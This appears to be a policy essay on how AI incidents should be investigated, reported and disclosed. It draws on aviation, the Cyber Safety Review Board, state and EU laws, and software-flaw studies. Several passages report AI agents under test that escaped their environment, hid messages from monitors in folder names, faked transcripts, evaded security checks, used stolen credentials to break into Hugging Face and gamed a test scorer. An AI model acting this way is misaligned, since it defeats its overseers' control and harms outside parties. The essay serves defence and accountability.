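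Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its inspectors, Anthropic could presumably end METR's contract.

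### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had asked for much more than it got at OpenAI. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, it proposed that developers log every incident in which their agents misbehave and commission deeper investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. They would first establish what happened, including whether the agents deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

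The investigators would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need full transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would have the developer train versions of the model without certain data, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

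The investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

METR already had evidence of a wider pattern. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, inventing results or covering their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and unpublished information. The count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, because a company that keeps better logs will find more of it. METR also rates each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what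 the user intended, and deceptiveness, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence (METR, 2026). These ratings could help in deciding which incidents deserve a full investigation.

### How aviation handles near misses and accidents

In US aviation, separate bodies handle near misses and accidents. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace and lands safely can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. If an aircraft crashes, the operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates.

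NASA's analysts read each near-miss report and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the people involved and return the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of filing. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. It also publishes a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, so a pilot at another airline can learn from the mistake without knowing who made it.

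Pilots have a practical reason to report, because federal regulations bar the FAA from using these reports to punish them unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still put it on record, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days and broke the rule inadvertently. The event must also not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

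The protection covers individuals, which would matter at an AI company. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using a message board to move around its network, and decided that the test didn't need to stop. Under a scheme like NASA's, one of the staff could have reported this confidentially to a body that neither employed nor regulated them. But once the agents had used other people's credentials, the event might have counted as a crime and lost the protection.

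The NTSB has much stronger powers. Congress made it independent of the transport department in 1975, and it can subpoena records and witnesses. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and others with technical knowledge to join an investigation as "parties", since it needs their engineers. Parties help establish the facts and may submit their own view of the cause, but the NTSB writes the analysis. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

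On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. About a month later, the NTSB said in a preliminary report that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place appeared to be missing. This gave airlines a specific problem to check for long before the final report came out in June 2025. In the meantime, a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. In response, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were gathering. By contrast, OpenAI approved the scope of its outside investigation, edited the result for confidentiality, and published its own account on the same day.

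The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, though the transport department must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it. Victims suing for damages can't use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence, but courts may admit its investigators' factual reports. These limits give the parties less reason to contest what the NTSB writes.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in the Department of Homeland Security the following year. Its members came from government and private companies. The board couldn't subpoena anyone, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

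Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate explanation uncorrected. In September 2023, Microsoft had written that the hackers probably got the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a fault. Microsoft told the board in November that this statement was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to.

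Until then, a security team at another company could have spent time searching crash dumps for keys because of a theory that Microsoft had no evidence for. An outside body with no power to compel anyone got Microsoft to correct its account.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. This ended the board before it could finish investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Because the board was created by executive order, not by statute like the NTSB, an incoming administration could dismiss its members with a memo. The White House's new AI task force was also created by the executive branch, and any investigating body it set up without Congress would be just as easy to close.

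### What companies must already report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require incident reports from developers of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires them, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, gives the detailed deadlines.

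| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
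| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
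| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; the office may pass reports to other parts of government | Largely follows California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Internal-only models | Covered | Covered | Doubtful, since the duty attaches once a model is on the market |
| What reaches practitioners | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An annual report | No routine warning |

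The triggers for compulsory reports are narrow. California's first trigger concerns a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and applies only if someone is hurt. The people who used Mythos Preview in April apparently took no weights and hurt nobody, so Anthropic probably had nothing to report. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

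The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to meeting the trigger for deception. The agents faked parts of their transcripts and, according to The Next Web's summary of the outside investigation, evaded automated security checks at both companies. But they were mostly trying to fool a test scorer, and OpenAI could argue that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

Even if California's law applied, its 15-day deadline would have added little. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company had told the public. If the deadlines were counted from the alert of 27 June instead, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, more than a week before the attack began, and California's 15 days on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. But the count starts only when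 the developer recognises an incident, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue.

The EU's rules leave a different gap for internal models. The Next Web pointed out that the duty to report might not cover the model mainly responsible, because it had never been on the market. But the outside investigators estimated that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to the public, so the duty might still apply. A regulator would have to decide whether a public model's behaviour in a private test counts, and whether the harm to Hugging Face was serious enough to require a report.

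Other defenders are unlikely to see a company's report in time to use it. California's office may send a report to federal agencies, which could warn a hospital, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so. An annual summary with the names removed will help legislators more than a security team that needs an address to block. None of these laws requires the developer to tell the victim, although separate data breach laws sometimes do. Lawmakers could change this fairly simply by requiring the developer to warn affected parties directly and setting a deadline for the authority to pass on anything others can act on.

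California goes further than the EU on internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Members of the public can also report incidents to the same office, so a researcher who found agents' messages on a public website could report them without relying on the developer. These provisions give the state at least some way to notice what a company has missed or left out.

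American officials can also demand records after an incident. The Next Web reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, weeks after 15 states had told it to preserve its documents. A subpoena can obtain material that a voluntary investigation would miss. But officials collect that material for a possible legal case, and prosecutors rarely share evidence with other companies while a case is open.

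### Whether compulsory reports would discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad reporting duties would deter companies from telling each other about near misses. Similarly, a developer that expects harsh findings may not invite outside investigators in, a risk the investigators at OpenAI were aware of.

That problem arises because investigators need the developer's invitation. The NTSB doesn't need Boeing's invitation to investigate an accident. If investigators had the legal power to examine the most serious AI incidents, developers could no longer choose whether to let them in, and investigators would have much less reason to be gentle. Investigators would still need developers to explain how their systems work, and developers could still be less forthcoming in interviews.

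Aviation's reporting system also addresses the Forum's own objection, because it separates voluntary reports from compulsory ones. Pilots report near misses to NASA voluntarily and with some protection, while operators must notify the NTSB of accidents. A law on AI incidents could similarly bar regulators from using what a company tells a sharing group, while still requiring a report of any event that harmed outsiders. OpenAI could then have told the Forum in May that its agents were reaching the internet, without that message counting against it. The break-in at Hugging Face would still have required a report, regardless of what OpenAI had told the Forum.

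The separation has limits. A regulator that can't use the May message could still learn the same facts from another source, and a cautious lawyer might advise against sending the message. Reports of near misses would also depend entirely on the voluntary channel. That channel doesn't appear to have carried a warning about OpenAI's agents before July 2026, even though few broad reporting duties existed then to deter one.

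The Forum's other complaint, that reports due too soon contain guesses, is easier to address. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a short first report, then updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer can therefore tell the authority on the fifth day that it doesn't yet know how the agents got out, and correct or complete the account later.

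## What an incident account must contain to help other defenders

A company can tell the right people about an incident promptly and still give them nothing to act on. Some practitioners would be satisfied with a clear account of what happened and what the company learned. Others also want traces they can search for in their own logs and enough evidence to judge whether the account is true.

Defenders need different evidence to search their own systems than to judge whether an incident account is true. A hospital checking its logs needs the intruder's network address much more than the intruder's country. A researcher who doubts a company's account needs to see the evidence supporting it, even if no attacker ever uses that address again.

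### How long indicators and methods stay useful

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the traces of an attack by how hard they are for the attacker to change, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. The attacker's methods are at the top, and file fingerprints and network addresses are near the bottom because an attacker can replace them in minutes.

AI agents can change the lower levels even faster. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a security vendor's analysis, reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used four different systems for controlling machines remotely in less than nine hours. Outside researchers found in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* that the agents also hid their code in nearly a million shortened web links. The agents used hundreds of different encodings, so a filter that recognised one would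 have missed the rest.

Their methods were much more familiar. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* breaks the attack into seven steps and notes that each already had a number in the standard catalogue of attack techniques. The agents read passwords and keys on a machine they had taken over, then used them to reach others, as human intruders have done for decades. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that only the speed and autonomy were new.

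Indicators remain useful for identifying past activity. The founders of Parse, a startup, learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. Unlike a general description of agents experimenting with web services, an address or account name from June would have helped Parse tell the agents apart from its customers, even if the agents had stopped using it by September.

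Some indicators are most useful within hours. On 11 July, the agents left a working cloud credential in a public repository. It expired about three or four hours later, and Hugging Face published its first notice four days after that, so only a direct warning to the credential's owner could have come in time.

### The GTG-1002 report and its critics

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish periodic threat reports about misuse of their models. A typical entry describes what the users tried to do, how the model helped, and how the developer responded, usually by banning their accounts. In its August 2025 report, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic said it had shared technical indicators with the authorities.

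On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002, which had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The report explained each phase of the campaign but gave no addresses, domain names or file fingerprints.

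Security researchers objected within days. A researcher who writes as djnn complained on a personal blog that the report gave no indicators to search for and no evidence for checking the link to China, and compared it unfavourably with a French government report on Russian hackers. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also criticised the lack of indicators. He thought existing detection tools would probably have caught the attack anyway, because the group relied on common open-source software.

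Given Beaumont's second point, fingerprints would have been of limited use, because the fingerprint of a common scanning tool also matches the copies that legitimate testers use. The group's addresses and server names would have been more useful, because another company could have checked whether the same machines had contacted its network in September. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some defenders may have received these details privately, but everyone else had to take the attribution on trust.

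Anthropic corrected its announcement the next day but added no indicators. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. An alarm set for thousands of requests per second would have missed the attack.

Outsiders can sometimes obtain such evidence themselves. An unsigned wiki article, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, describes how the company Gambit Security recovered an attacker's materials. The materials suggested that one person had used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. If different companies ran the two platforms, neither company could have reconstructed the whole campaign from its own records.

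### Three accounts compared

Hugging Face's detailed timeline of 27 July and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August contain much more information that readers can check than the GTG-1002 report does. The table compares all three.

| | Anthropic on GTG-1002 | Hugging Face's timeline | OpenAI's technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 November 2025, about two months after Anthropic detected the campaign | 27 July 2026, two weeks after the intrusion ended | 26 August 2026, about six weeks after it ended |
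| Indicators | None | Removed or made generic | Identifiers for software flaws, but no attacker addresses or account names in the chronology |
| Methods | Each phase in general terms | Representative commands, with times | A day-by-day account, including earlier events in May and June |
| Evidence for attribution | A statement of high confidence | Agents' logs, recovered from an outside machine; OpenAI had already admitted its role | Matching credentials, server name and storage account |
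| Model named | Claude, through Claude Code | OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol six days earlier | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed internal model |
| Uncertainty stated | Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings | The agents' motive, presented as a belief | Several harms for which OpenAI found no evidence |
| Advice | Use AI for defence; improve safeguards | Signs that an agent is at work; how to investigate one | Build independent layers of prevention, detection and mitigation |

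Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is the most useful of the three accounts to another security team because it explains how the agents entered, what they did next, and how responders reconstructed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day. Of the 17,613 actions, 7,677 took place on Saturday 11 July, when the agents spread through Hugging Face's internal systems. A security chief could use these figures to argue for better weekend staffing, although Fortune reports that most of the actions failed.

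The timeline also gives evidence for some of its reassurances. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* recounts that an agent logged in to an internal database at 19:59 on 11 July with a password it had found on a compromised machine. Hugging Face checked the audit log for the whole period of the intrusion and found that the compromised machines had written nothing to the database. Readers can't inspect the log, but they know what kind of record supports the claim and can check whether their own databases would keep one.

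OpenAI's report is stronger on attribution because it describes the traces that appeared in both companies' investigations. It is also careful about some findings. For example, OpenAI confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted piece of test software in an internal store with their own version, but found no evidence that any other task had run the replacement.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator control. Deleting the intruders' accounts would not have been enough, because anyone with the key could create new credentials. This detail would help other companies clean up after a similar attack, even if the account left out the names of OpenAI's servers.

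Both companies withheld names. Hugging Face's companion replay shows the attack techniques as observed, but with credentials, server names and indicators removed or made generic. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not identify the owners of the four outside accounts its agents had entered. Withholding names protects victims from publicity, but if OpenAI missed a service in its private warnings, that service can't learn of the problem from the public account.

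Outsiders later filled some of the gaps. The vendor whose findings SC Media published retrieved 510 files from two public repositories the agents had used for storage. Copies also remained on VirusTotal, a service where researchers examine suspicious files. Swarm traces reconstructed more than 80,000 pieces of code from the shortened links. Hugging Face told the researchers it knew the agents had used link shorteners but had not known about this list, which had been public for more than two months. It recognised the contents as duplicates of material it already had, and had cancelled the exposed keys in July. A public description of the technique in July might have led someone to the list sooner.

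The accounts also show why writers should separate an attacker's actions from its motive. Hugging Face wrote that it "believed" the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded from the agents' reasoning that the scoring program was the main target. The files alone could not have established the motive. SC Media's analysis found tools for searching backups and cloud accounts that went well beyond what a search for test answers required. It found nothing in them to distinguish the agents from an intruder with broader aims. Because Hugging Face had presented the motive as a belief, readers could revise it without doubting the recorded actions.

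### Turning an account into detection rules

After Hugging Face published its timeline, the security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules it already offered customers. Elastic didn't need the agents' addresses to do this. For example, a program that processes uploaded datasets rarely needs to open a command shell, so Elastic pointed customers to rules that raise an alarm when such a program opens one.

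Elastic recommended concentrating on four outcomes: a data-processing program starting something unexpected, a process collecting credentials, someone using those credentials in an unusual way, and a new or AI-related program contacting an unfamiliar destination. It advised customers to keep alarms for these outcomes on even for AI agents they had approved, since those agents can also misbehave.

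Elastic also passed on what Hugging Face's responders had noticed about the agents' behavior. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed expert moves with pointless or malformed commands, and left the names of test tasks in their searches, which human intruders rarely do. Elastic suggested using these signs to interpret other alarms, but not blocking activity based on them alone.

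Elastic's work shows that a vendor can turn a detailed account of methods into practical guidance, but not that the guidance stopped an attack. The rules already existed, and Elastic did not claim they would catch every variation the agents tried. Elastic also replayed the intrusion through another of its products, which uses AI to connect related alarms, but it used mock data based on public reports. Neither company had published a full list of the programs that processed the datasets, so Elastic could only offer examples of what customers should watch.

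Elastic also sells the products it was recommending. Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* describes a similar exercise, in which the security company modelled the attack against its own platform. A better test would be to run such detection rules over Hugging Face's original logs and count how many stages they caught, how early, and how many false alarms they raised on an ordinary day. Even a good result would not prove that anyone would have stopped the agents, because Hugging Face's monitoring had connected the signals but had not alerted the staff on call.

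### Why agents' failures fit poorly into existing formats

A flaw found in a widely used program usually receives a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The maker releases a patch, and users can check whether they have installed it. This process worked for the software the agents exploited in July. OpenAI's report lists CVE numbers for one flaw in Artifactory, the package server through which the agents escaped, and for another in the Linux operating system.

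The format doesn't work for what the agents did with access they already had. In May, they began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, using credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. OpenAI says they exploited no vulnerability to do this, so Artifactory's maker had nothing to patch and there was no flaw to assign a number to. The notes still helped the agents reach the internet later that month.

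A fixed signature would not have solved the problem either. The agents first wrote their notes in files. After OpenAI tightened the server's settings on 5 and 6 July, agents found on 8 July that they could put messages in folder names instead, which an alarm that looked for the old files would have missed. The description "agents that should be working separately are exchanging messages" covers both methods, but someone has to turn it into a test for each system.

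The model's name doesn't identify the problem precisely. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in these tests without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so a customer can't assume that the public model would or wouldn't behave the same way. A useful record of an agent's failure would therefore include the model and version, its task, the tools and permissions it had, which safeguards were off, how the developer noticed the failure, and whether the behaviour returned after the fix. SAFE, the proposed industry exchange, would ask members for some of this.

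### How MITRE ATLAS records AI incidents

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes the closest thing to a common format for incident accounts. Its ATT&CK catalogue gives a number to each known technique for attacking computer networks, so that different organisations can tell when they mean the same one. MITRE ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems, and also includes case studies that break an incident into steps and link each step to a numbered technique.

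Stolen access to a restricted model fits this format well. Suppose a thief finds a key that an employee left in a public file, signs in with it and queries the model. ATLAS has entries for unsecured credentials (AML.T0055), the use of valid accounts, and access to a model through its API. An analyst who reads the sequence can check each step against their own defences without learning whose key it was.

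In October 2024, MITRE and a group of companies launched AI Incident Sharing, a scheme for collecting reports that companies might not want to publish. Anyone can submit an incident through a website. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the anonymised reports with participating organisations. It also considers an organisation for membership if it submits a report. The scheme can therefore pass on lessons from incidents that never become public case studies. Anonymity encourages reporting, but it also makes the reports harder to check.

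The July attack fits ATLAS less well. Elastic used ATLAS entries for unsecured credentials and for tampering with the data that an AI system depends on. These describe how the agents got into Hugging Face but not why models taking a test attacked another company. Elastic also had to name an adversary and a victim in a standard diagram. It listed OpenAI's models as the adversary, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose own systems the models had broken into, as victims. That is accurate, but a reader who saw only the diagram might think an outsider had taken control of the models. An ATLAS entry for such a case needs a sentence saying that nobody told the models to attack.

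### A specimen notice

The notice below concerns an invented developer, Larkfield, and its restricted model, Heron. It is for Heron's customers and the security firms that work with them. The network addresses come from ranges reserved for examples.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | TLP:AMBER. You may share this within your organisation and with clients who need it. |
| Version | Version 1, 9 March, 14:00 UTC. Next update by 11 March, 14:00 UTC. |
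| What happened | Someone used a contractor's stolen credentials to reach Heron between 02:10 UTC on 6 March and 21:40 UTC on 8 March. Larkfield has cancelled the credentials. |
| Search for | Sign-in attempts since 1 March from 203.0.113.47 or 198.51.100.22, or with the account name lf-eval-07. |
| What the intruder did | Sent about 1,900 requests, mostly about possible flaws in two companies' remote-access products. Larkfield has told both companies. |
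| Confirmed | Larkfield's access logs cover the whole period and show no access to other customers' sessions. |
| Not yet known | Who the intruder was, how they stole the credentials, and whether they have used Heron's answers against anyone. |
| What to do | If you find a match, keep the logs, replace the credentials involved and call Larkfield. Larkfield has told the contractor's other clients directly. |
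| Contact | Larkfield's incident line, open at all hours. Quote LF-0309. |

A customer could start searching within minutes of receiving this notice. It leaves out the intruder's prompts, Heron's answers and the suspected flaws, none of which the customer needs for the search. It also leaves out the names of the contractor and the two software companies, but Larkfield has contacted everyone who has to act on those names. A public version could drop the addresses and the account name and keep almost everything else.

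Larkfield also lists the dates to search separately from the dates of known access. If it later finds that the intruder first signed in on 20 February, version 2 should open with that date and ask recipients to search again. Otherwise, a customer that found nothing after 1 March would still believe it was safe.

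## Whether publishing details helps attackers more than defenders

Larkfield's notice leaves out the software flaws that the intruder asked about, because any reader could try them. It includes the intruder's addresses, even though the intruder might see the notice and switch to new ones. In both cases, publishing the detail is worthwhile if it helps defenders prevent more harm than it helps newly informed attackers cause. Attackers who already knew the detail don't count, because withholding it would not have stopped them.

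Whether publishing details helps attackers more than defenders depends mainly on whether attackers already know them, whether a fix exists, how many defenders can act on them, and how fast each side moves. Researchers have measured some of these factors for software flaws, but apparently not for incidents involving AI models, so the evidence on software flaws has to be the starting point.

### What studies of software flaws found

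Supporters of publication argue that companies fix flaws sooner when the public knows about them. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using data from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of them. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. In a hypothetical case where a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would raise that chance to about 5% and cut the median wait from 34 days to 14.

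Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. A second data set gave consistent results. The study doesn't show that publicity leads vendors to write safer software in the first place. An older analysis, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no good data for that claim.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that became public at once (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws whose finders had first told the vendor or security companies privately (limited disclosure). They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks for signs of attack, at 960 firms. They matched the alerts to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of flaws. According to Bhattacharya's seminar summary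 of the study, the alerts dated from 2006 and 2007 and came from clients of a single security provider.

Attacks spread faster and reached more firms under full disclosure than under limited disclosure, and a firm that hadn't yet been attacked was more likely to suffer its first attack on any given day. Yet the total number of attacks was about the same, because they started and ended sooner. In LSE Business Review, the researchers explain that attackers abandon a flaw once it stops working, so the earlier end suggests that full disclosure also speeds up defenders. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

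Immediate disclosure probably had small effects on the reach and volume of attacks. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier paper on 960 clients of a security provider, found that it slightly increased the share of targets attacked and slightly reduced the total volume of attacks. The main change was that attacks came sooner.

The same number of attacks could do more damage if they came earlier, because more machines would still be unpatched. Alerts record attempts rather than break-ins, so they would not show this difference. The 2015 study also found a stronger effect when vendors and researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. AI models have made such busy periods more common, which is a reason for caution about immediate publication today.

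Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure*, found that flaws with a patch attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or published flaws without one. Releasing a patch may therefore increase the risk to users who don't install it.

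*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* tracked server software at more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57% used software with severe known flaws even when secure versions were available.

### How quickly attackers use published exploits

Attackers may now move much faster than they did in 2006. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) covers flaws with a public proof of concept, meaning code that demonstrates a working attack. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation of these flaws that CrowdStrike observed took place within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure is CrowdStrike's own count, and the company sells protection against fast attacks.

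CrowdStrike's 88% is also a share of exploitation, not of flaws. If attackers used one popular flaw 88 times in the first two days and twelve other flaws once each a month later, the figure would still be 88%, although attackers had moved quickly on only one flaw in thirteen. Flaws that nobody exploited aren't counted. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) described the figure as 88% of "cases", which readers could take to mean that attackers adopt 88% of published exploits within two days.

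One case in the report shows how quickly attacks can follow publication. On 3 December 2025, details of React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, became public together with patches. Within 24 hours, working exploits were circulating and two groups that CrowdStrike links to China had begun attacking. Over the first four days, CrowdStrike followed up more than 800 signs of suspected exploitation at more than 80 victims.

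In the second case, a researcher published an exploit for a Linux flaw called CopyFail on 29 April 2026, before several major versions of Linux had a patch. The flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Just over 20 hours after publication, CrowdStrike found a group linked to Belarus using the exploit against a Ukrainian government body. The group had changed the public code only slightly, so the publication almost certainly helped it. But defenders also used the code to test whether the flaw affected their machines, and testing made up about 94% of the CopyFail activity that CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours.

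CrowdStrike says this speed-up in exploitation began before frontier AI models were widely used in vulnerability research, though it expects them to shorten the time to exploitation further. Faster exploitation hasn't so far produced a matching surge in the intrusions the company records, which rose by about 4% over the year, compared with 27% the year before. The comparison is rough because the company had started to include automated attacks, and it warns against reading the 4% figure as a fall in risk.

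### The 90-day period and flaws found by AI

Anthropic withheld most of what Mythos Preview had found because the details would have put users who hadn't yet installed a patch at risk. It promised to publish much more detail once patches were widely deployed. Waiting for patches to be installed is more cautious than waiting for them to exist, because many organisations keep running old software.

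The wait for a patch may be long. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 that it had yet to report. The number of known patches was low partly because most of the 90-day periods had barely begun and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

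Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, thinks the 90-day disclosure window has become too long. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he believes AI has undermined four assumptions behind it: that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, that anyone else who finds it will take their time, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to work out an exploit from a released patch.

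Anand gives two examples from the spring. When he reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free, he learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced specialists days.

His third example is a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, which the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a week after CopyFail. Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches, but other people had found the same class of flaw independently and published it within hours. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

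Anand concludes that vendors should treat critical flaws as emergencies, researchers should press for shorter deadlines, and administrators should install patches at once. Three selected examples can't show how often secrecy fails, and the half-hour an expert spent may not be typical. The eleven reports are still worrying, because an attacker who finds the same flaw has no reason to report it.

Shorter deadlines wouldn't give maintainers more time or help, though. If a volunteer can't finish a patch in 30 days, publishing on day 31 reveals the flaw to attackers before users can fix it. The cybersecurity policy specialist Melissa Hathaway addresses that shortage more directly in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She calls for governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations to coordinate disclosure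 and patching, and for sustained investment in automated repair.

One compromise would be to keep the long period as a default and shorten it when a second person reports the same flaw. A second report is evidence that the flaw is no longer secret, and the vendor could then fix it ahead of others. This would not detect attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody, but vendors would at least be acting on the evidence they have.

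### How a fix can reverse the answer

These numbers are invented for illustration. Someone finds a flaw in a program that 1,000 companies use. No patch exists yet, and a few attackers already know about the flaw. If the finder doesn't publish the details, those attackers would break into 1% of the companies over the next month. If the finder does publish, 200 companies would switch the program off, but more attackers would learn of the flaw and break into 5% of the remaining 800.

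Once a patch exists, the finder has to compare the results of explaining the danger with those of saying nothing. Suppose 300 companies install the patch within a month if the vendor releases it without explanation, and attackers who have studied it break into 4% of the others. If the finder also explains the danger, 800 companies install it in that time, but attackers break into 5% of the others.

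| Situation | Companies still exposed | Share broken into | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, details secret | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| No patch, details public | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Patch out, no explanation | 700 | 4% | 28 |
| Patch out, details public | 200 | 5% | 10 |

Keeping the details secret before the patch is released prevents 30 break-ins, and publishing them afterwards prevents 18. Before the release, almost no one except attackers can use the details. Afterwards, attackers can learn much of what they need from the patch, and many companies won't hurry to install it until someone explains why they should.

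The result also depends on how many companies respond. If the explanation persuaded only 400 of them to install the patch, attackers would break into 30, slightly more than if the finder had said nothing. If it persuaded 440, the number of break-ins would be the same either way. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* reports a high rate of neglected updates, which is a reason to send clear instructions along with the technical details.

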